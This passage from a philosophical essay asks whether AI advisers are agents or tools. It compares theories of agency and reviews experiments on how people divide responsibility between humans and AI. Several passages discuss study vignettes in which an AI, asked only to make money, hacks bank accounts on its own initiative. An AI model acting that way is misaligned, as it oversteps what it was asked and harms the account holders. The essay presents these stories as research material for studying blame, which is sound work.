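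van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reject scales because we treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. We move our mugs once we know that a cat likes to push them off the table. They define agents as systems that "things can be up to", and they explain this by three factors that shape what an agent does and that its actions change in turn. These are its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its repertoire of possible behaviour, and its environment. An agent must also form goals beyond those it started with, like a monkey that learns to crack nuts with a stone and then tries to crack everything else it finds.

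This excludes thermostats and single-celled organisms, which respond as their kind does rather than as their own past has taught them. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not yet agents, although the residents of the simulated town Smallville arguably were within their simulation. Version C would qualify if, for example, it found over several months that Friday's clotting results arrive too late to act on, and began trying to get the tests moved to Thursday. In 2024 such a system was largely a proposal, but in the 2026 update of their paper, Chai and Railton wrote that most modern AI agents have components for memory, planning, tool use and continual adaptation. It is still uncertain whether these systems form new goals or just steps towards the goals that people gave them.

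This threshold excludes bacteria, so it may be too high, since a bacterium does seem to do something. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil grant that a bacterium keeps itself going, but they call this a simpler kind of autonomy that falls short of agency. They took people and higher animals as their model cases, while Barandiaran and colleagues took the cell, and each definition fits the cases it was based on.

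### Group agency

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent has mental states that represent how things are, mental states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. They define these states by what they do, so a group can have them if its procedures play the right role. The book often appears alongside accounts that need no mental states because it treats companies, courts and committees as agents, although none of them has a brain or feelings of its own.

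Their main argument is that a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three pharmacists vote on whether a drug is effective and whether it is safe enough. They have agreed that the hospital should stock it only if it is both.

| | Works | Safe enough | Stock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second pharmacist | Yes | No | No |
| Third pharmacist | No | Yes | No |
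| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each pharmacist is consistent, the majority view is not. To act coherently, the committee needs a procedure that can overrule a majority. It might, for example, let the first two votes settle the third, and so stock a drug that two of its three members would refuse. That decision fits the committee's view of the drug rather than the view of most of its members, which is a good reason to say the committee has a view of its own.

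If the hospital is an agent of this kind, it may be the agent behind version A's warnings. The committee wants to prevent bleeds, judges that two drugs interact and has the pair added to the list, so the warning implements the committee's decision. List and Pettit's account also removes some objections to counting version C as an agent, since a state defined by its function needs no particular biology and perhaps no consciousness. We would still have to find out whether version C has states that function as beliefs and desires, and the evidence from probes and choice experiments is directly relevant to that question.

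A functional definition risks counting too many things as agents. One of List and Pettit's examples of an agent is a small robot that moves around a table setting fallen cylinders upright. If that robot qualifies, a thermostat that "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer might seem to qualify too. They can reply that the robot pursues its end in different ways as the cylinders move, while a thermostat makes one response to one reading, so we learn nothing more by attributing attitudes to it.

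In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that a concept of agency based on intention can't show that groups or combinations of people and machines are autonomous agents, but that the approach behind minimal agency can. List and Pettit would reject the claim about intention. If the claim about minimal agency is right, version C could be part of an agent without being one itself. For example, a hospital ward might sustain itself and regulate its dealings with the outside world partly through the advice that version C gives the ward's doctors.

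### Whether goals and norms are desires under another name

All these accounts except Floridi and Sanders's use the word "goal" or "norm", and a critic may suspect that these are desires under another name. Barandiaran and colleagues use the two words interchangeably and leave desires for accounts of more elaborate agents. Their norms differ from desires, because a doctor can want a cigarette that will harm her, but a norm that comes from her body's self-maintenance can't favour one. A desire also represents what is wanted and leads to different actions when combined with different beliefs, whereas a cell needs the right concentration of sugar whether or not anything in it represents that need.

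But because such norms aren't desires, they can't explain everything a desire can. Davidson's primary reason shows what the agent saw in an action. The bacterium's norm explains why sugar is good for it without implying that it sees anything in swimming towards the sugar. Minimal agency is therefore best understood as a simpler kind of agency, which something could have without ever acting for a reason.

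The graded accounts reintroduce desire more openly. Dung treats "goal", "preference" and "want" as interchangeable even on the lowest dimension, though only in the sense that Dennett's intentional stance allows. The fifth and highest dimension adds beliefs and an ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung offers these as jointly sufficient for acting for reasons but leaves open whether they are necessary. If they were, Dung would require more than Davidson did, since Davidson's man who gives in to a lifelong yen to drink paint need not reflect on anything. At the symposium that Facal describes, Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal, intentional and rational agency, with beliefs and desires first appearing at the second level.

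Chai and Railton's third capacity, expectation, reintroduces something like Davidson's pair. It combines what a system represents with what it values to give each available option an expected value. Any account that allows a system several goals also raises Shea's question of what keeps the pursuit of one goal from undermining the others.

Version C fails the test of minimal agency because its advice does nothing to sustain the system. It passes Floridi and Sanders's test over the course of a conversation, but a spam filter might pass too. It does best on the accounts that credit it with representing a patient's condition, valuing some outcomes over others and choosing its advice accordingly, but realists and interpretivists were already arguing about those abilities under the names of belief and desire.

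## Whether machine advisers need a category of their own

If no existing account of agency fits version C well, we might want a new category for it. Longin proposes a status for AI advisers between tool and human agent. This is easy to confuse with minimal agency, a kind of agency that is defined without reference to mental states and that a bacterium can have.

Neither proposal implies the other. A bacterium can have minimal agency without having a status between tool and human agent. That intermediate status could also require mental states. Version C might have beliefs and passing preferences but no lasting intentions, and we could define the status by that combination. So whether agency requires mental states doesn't settle whether Longin's proposal succeeds.

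### The case for a status in between

Longin objects that the strict concept of agency excludes every AI system while the minimal one includes them all. The dissertation places tools and people at opposite ends of two scales, one for independent processing and one for independent goals. Robot vacuum cleaners are close to tools because their developers dictate how they process a few sensor readings. Game-playing engines that work out their own strategies are closer to people. AI advisers fall somewhere in the middle, as "more than tools but less than humans".

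A single extra category for AI advisers may have the same fault that Longin finds in minimal agency. If it covers all of them, it groups a steering wheel that vibrates before a collision with an assistant that can discuss a patient's history.

Longin also wavers between claiming that only a gradual notion of agency can capture AI systems, which suggests many small differences, and claiming that AI advisers form a "unique ontological category", a distinct sort of thing. The second claim is much stronger, and most of the new evidence for it comes from an experiment on how people assign responsibility.

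### The experiment with car warnings

Longin and colleagues recruited 1,100 people online and kept the 940 who passed their quality checks. Each person read one short story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. The driver's car had a warning system that was either on or off. In the main study, with 746 people, the system was an AI assistant that either spoke to the driver or made the steering wheel vibrate. The cars crashed in half of the stories, and the driver avoided the crash in the rest. In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers removed the AI label from the warning system and used only the version with a crash.

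Participants then rated how much they agreed that the driver was responsible for what happened, and did the same for the warning system. The scale ran from −100 ("completely disagree") to 100 ("completely agree"). The table gives the change in the average rating when the system was on instead of off.

| Warning system | Outcome | Driver | Warning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Crash | 28 lower | 47 higher |
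| AI | No crash | 43 lower | 137 higher |
| Non-AI | Crash | 17 lower | 14 lower |

Participants rated an active AI assistant 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the cars collided, while the driver's own rating hardly changed. The assistant's rating was 68 points below the driver's after a crash and about equal to it when there was no crash. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Yet participants in every condition strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool.

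Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility between a driver and an AI adviser but not between a driver and a non-AI device, though the result for crashes is weaker than this suggests. With the AI on, the driver's average rating was 28 points below a rating that could be at most 100, so it was at most 72. The assistant's average was another 68 points lower, so it was at most 4, close to "neither agree nor disagree". The AI made people less sure that the warning system bore no responsibility for the crash, but on average they did not clearly hold it responsible.

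The driver's rating also fell by 17 points with the non-AI device. This effect was not reliable in the researchers' main statistical model, but its range of plausible values overlaps with the range for the AI. The evidence that AI changes how people see the device is therefore stronger than the evidence that only AI takes responsibility away from the driver.

The largest effect was the credit the AI received for an avoided crash, but the researchers did not test whether a non-AI device would also receive credit. It might, since people readily say that a seat belt saved someone's life. *People hold smart AI assistants responsible for outcomes* (2023), LMU Munich's press release about the study, quotes Bahrami's suggestion that people apply looser standards when no harm follows. Alternatively, people may treat all advisers this way. Longin and colleagues cite earlier research in which human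 advisers also received more credit than blame.

### Later studies of shared responsibility

More recent studies compare AI systems with people, or with AI systems in other roles, rather than with non-AI devices. They help show how people classify an AI adviser, though they don't repeat the car experiment.

The closest successor is an experiment by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice written by a person or by GPT-4. Another 633 people then judged these choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker. These judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. When the decision-maker had followed advice to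 be selfish, the judges spent 4.35 points if the advice came from a person and 4.33 if it came from the AI. They considered the decision-maker more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but did not punish them more.

AI advice worked as an excuse just as well as human advice did. This doesn't imply that the AI was an agent, because a misleading road sign can also excuse a driver.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described to participants a bank employee who handled loans with either an AI or a human colleague. When the team made a mistake and nobody could tell who had caused it, participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, if the colleague was an AI. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee. The difference was linked to a belief that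 AI has less autonomy, not to beliefs about whether it has a mind.

This result is consistent with the car experiment, in which the AI reduced the driver's responsibility, because the two studies made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared an active AI with an inactive one, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person. Both results fit the idea that an AI partner takes some responsibility from a human user, but less than another person would. Longin's phrase "more than tools but less than humans" therefore describes how people judge quite accurately.

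How much credit or blame an AI gets depends on who is judging. People who read about someone else's driving gave the AI more credit than blame, but students in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, judging their own work with ChatGPT, tended to claim the credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for errors. A patient and her doctor might likewise disagree about how much responsibility version C bears for the same recommendation.

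### What people's judgements can show

Longin treats responsibility as a test of perceived agency, assuming that people hold something responsible only if they see it as an agent. But the participants held the assistant responsible while calling it a tool. Either their judgements were inconsistent, or they were using "responsible" in a sense that can apply to tools. Ratings of causal influence followed the same pattern as ratings of responsibility, which fits the second explanation, but so did ratings of praise and blame, which fits it less well.

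Even if people see AI advisers as partial agents, it doesn't follow that they are. The assistants in the car experiment were fictional, and the warnings served the same purpose with and without the AI label, so participants had no evidence about beliefs or goals in any real system. Their ratings of the AI also depended heavily on whether the cars crashed, although the assistant gave a warning in both cases. Whether an assistant is more than a tool can't depend on whether a driver brakes in time after hearing its warning.

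Judgements can also change with how someone describes a system. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, compared two versions of a story in which a user makes the harmless request that an AI make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. When the story described a single AI system, people rated the user's blame at about 50 out of 100 on average. When it divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an agentic tool that carried it out, the average fell to 28.

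A defender of the new category could reply that some statuses depend on what people think. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and a status between tool and agent might be social in the same way. The experiments would then be relevant, but as evidence about a social practice, not about whether version C acts. We would also have to ask whether the practice is a good one. *Rethinking personhood and agency* separates what people attribute to AI from what they should attribute to it, and warns that people who see a diagnostic system as "the decider" may follow it without checking. If so, giving such systems an official status between tool and agent could make people even less likely to check.

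### Whether degrees of agency are enough

One reason to reject the new category is that we can already describe the differences between AI systems as differences of degree. An internal state can satisfy the conditions for belief more or less well, and a goal can be more or less stable. With a profile of agency, such as Dung's five dimensions, we can also say that version C plans better than a thermostat but has less direct effect on the world.

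Longin can answer that we often need a few distinct stages even when abilities develop gradually. The dissertation gives the example of German law, under which children below 14 have no criminal responsibility, those from 14 to 17 have partial responsibility, and adults from 18 have full responsibility. A hospital might similarly need to decide which systems can answer a doctor directly and which need a pharmacist to check their answers first.

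This is a good argument for dividing systems into stages, but the stages would depend on what the hospital needed them for. A system safe enough to recommend meals might not be safe enough to recommend warfarin doses. Age also works as a rough guide for children because their abilities tend to develop together, but an AI system's abilities don't have to. For example, a chess engine works out moves that no person would find, but its only aim is to win the game. On Longin's two scales, it would be high on independent processing and low on independence of goals, and calling it "in between" would hide the difference.

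### Whether "tool" is already broad enough

The participants in the car experiment may have been right that AI advisers are tools. Something can be more than a basic tool, as Longin defines it, and still be a tool. An autopilot is more than a basic tool because it processes information independently and pursues a goal, at least in a modest sense, but it is still a tool that pilots use.

A defender of the category can point out that we deal with version C in ways that make no sense with an autopilot. The doctor can ask version C why it recommends the once-daily tablet, object that the patient forgets her medicines, and get different advice. If the advice is bad, she may look for a mistake in the reasoning as well as a fault in the machine. Calling version C a tool doesn't explain these real differences. But they don't apply to version A, the list of drug pairs, or to version B, the dosing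 model, so they support a category for some conversational systems, not for advisers in general.

Placing tools and agents at opposite ends of a scale is also a problem, because "tool" describes how someone uses a thing and "agent" describes what the thing itself can do. A guide dog is an aid that its owner uses to cross the road, and it has aims and perceptions of its own, so it is both an aid and an agent rather than something halfway between. The hospital could likewise use version C as a tool even if it has beliefs and desires that cause its advice. If it has none, being more sophisticated than a hammer doesn't make it partly an agent.

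### Whether makers and users can carry the responsibility

Another objection is that we can assign responsibility without settling what AI systems are. Under current US law on accidental harm, an AI system can't be a defendant or pay compensation, so courts have to trace responsibility to a person or a company. A Colorado law passed in 2026 divides fault between developers and deployers of automated decision systems in certain discrimination cases. Neither rule requires a category between tool and agent.

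Defenders may appeal to what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises the argument, learning systems can be so unpredictable and opaque that it is hard to hold their designers or operators fully responsible for a particular outcome. The worry is that if the system can't be responsible either, nobody will be.

When an AI can't be held at fault, people may unfairly blame someone else instead. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a weight-loss plan. About 36 percent gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending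 on the measure used, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

This can be expensive for the victim. Suppose a patient suffers a bleed that costs her $100,000, and a juror assigns 50 percent of the fault to the hospital, 20 percent to the doctor and 30 percent to version C. On learning that version C can't be at fault, the juror moves 20 of its 30 points to the hospital and the other 10 to the patient, who forgot to mention that she takes warfarin. She can now recover at most $90,000 where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, and nothing where any fault by the victim rules out compensation.

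These results suggest that people don't automatically shift an AI's share of the blame to the company that deployed it. But giving version C an intermediate status wouldn't help the patient, because version C has no money and, as far as we know, nobody can punish it. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose a narrow change in the law. If a company or user used generative AI without reasonable care, the victim could collect her full compensation from any one party at fault. This would protect a patient if much of the blame fell on a user who couldn't pay, and it doesn't require deciding whether the AI is an agent.

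Carro and Lagnado also found that people readily hold developers responsible when a story mentions them. Adding a developer to the hacking story lowered the ratings for the user but left those for the AI largely unchanged. An account that assigns all responsibility to people therefore fails to capture how we think about blame, but the law often departs from ordinary blame for good reasons, such as making sure that someone can pay.

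### Adviser as a role or a kind

"Adviser" may be the name of a role, like "passenger" or "witness". A pharmacist is an adviser when she recommends a drug and stops being one when she dispenses it, without becoming a different kind of being. Version C could likewise recommend an antibiotic in one hospital and order it in another, using the same language model. Longin also separates advisers from partners by what they do, such as warning or braking. We usually define roles this way, so the distinction gives us no reason to think that advisers and partners are different kinds of thing.

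Experiments suggest that an AI's role strongly affects how people judge it. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 people a story about a legal decision that went wrong because someone had given too little weight to mitigating information. On a scale from 1 to 7, the AI's average responsibility was 1.99 when it only searched for and organised documents, 3.22 when it recommended a decision, and 4.76 when it did most of the analysis. The human reviewer's average fell from 5.56 to 4.44, then 3.87. The three stories also differed in how much authority the reviewer had and how easily they could intervene, so we can't tell which change mattered most. But the low rating for the search aid counts against the idea that people share out responsibility merely because an AI is present.

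Carro and Lagnado tested role and kind together by swapping the roles of a person and an AI across stories. In some stories, one told the other to hack bank accounts. In the rest, one told the other only to make money, and the other chose to do it by hacking. The table gives the average blame out of 100.

| Who instructed whom | Instruction | Blame for instructor | Blame for the one who hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
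| Person instructed AI | Hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| AI instructed person | Hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
| Person instructed AI | Make money | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructed person | Make money | 26 | 94 |

In every role, people blamed the AI less than a person in the same position. This gives the defender some support, because it shows that people respond to what something is as well as to what it does. But blame for the AI ranged from 26 to 74 depending on its role, and was lowest when the AI only set a harmless goal, the role most like an adviser's.

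Longin could give up the claim about advisers and apply the intermediate status to AI systems of a certain kind, whatever their job. Most of the dissertation's argument is about AI systems in general. The category would then include robots and self-driving cars, and giving advice would not be part of its definition. Longin could instead accept that the status is a role and argue that roles matter. An expert witness has special duties, and we might want similar duties to apply to whatever gives medical advice. But people can fill that role too, so it wouldn't be a status between tools and people.

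### What a new category would have to explain

A useful category lets us infer more about a thing than the facts we used to classify it. If an unfamiliar animal feeds its young on milk, for example, we can classify it as a mammal and expect it to be warm-blooded. Classifying version C as "between a tool and a human agent" lets us infer very little that we couldn't already work out from its design, internal states and connection to the hospital's ordering system.

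To be useful in this way, the category would need a condition for membership that doesn't depend on whether someone calls a system "AI" or whether its advice turns out well. Version A should probably fail the condition, and a system that meets it shouldn't stop belonging just because a doctor begins to review its orders. Most importantly, membership should let us predict something new. Suppose we found that systems that give the same advice when a doctor rewords a question are also much more likely to withdraw that advice when given a good reason, and to keep favouring the patient's safety when the doctor hints at a different preference. These abilities might then mark out a real kind.

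Researchers could test this by measuring such abilities in many systems and checking whether they occur together. Existing results give some reason to doubt that they do, since models can represent whether a statement is true without using that information in their answers, and can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones they rank highly. If the abilities did occur together in later systems, there would be a good case for a new category. But the category would be defined by those abilities rather than by giving advice, so it could also include a system that ordered the tablet itself.
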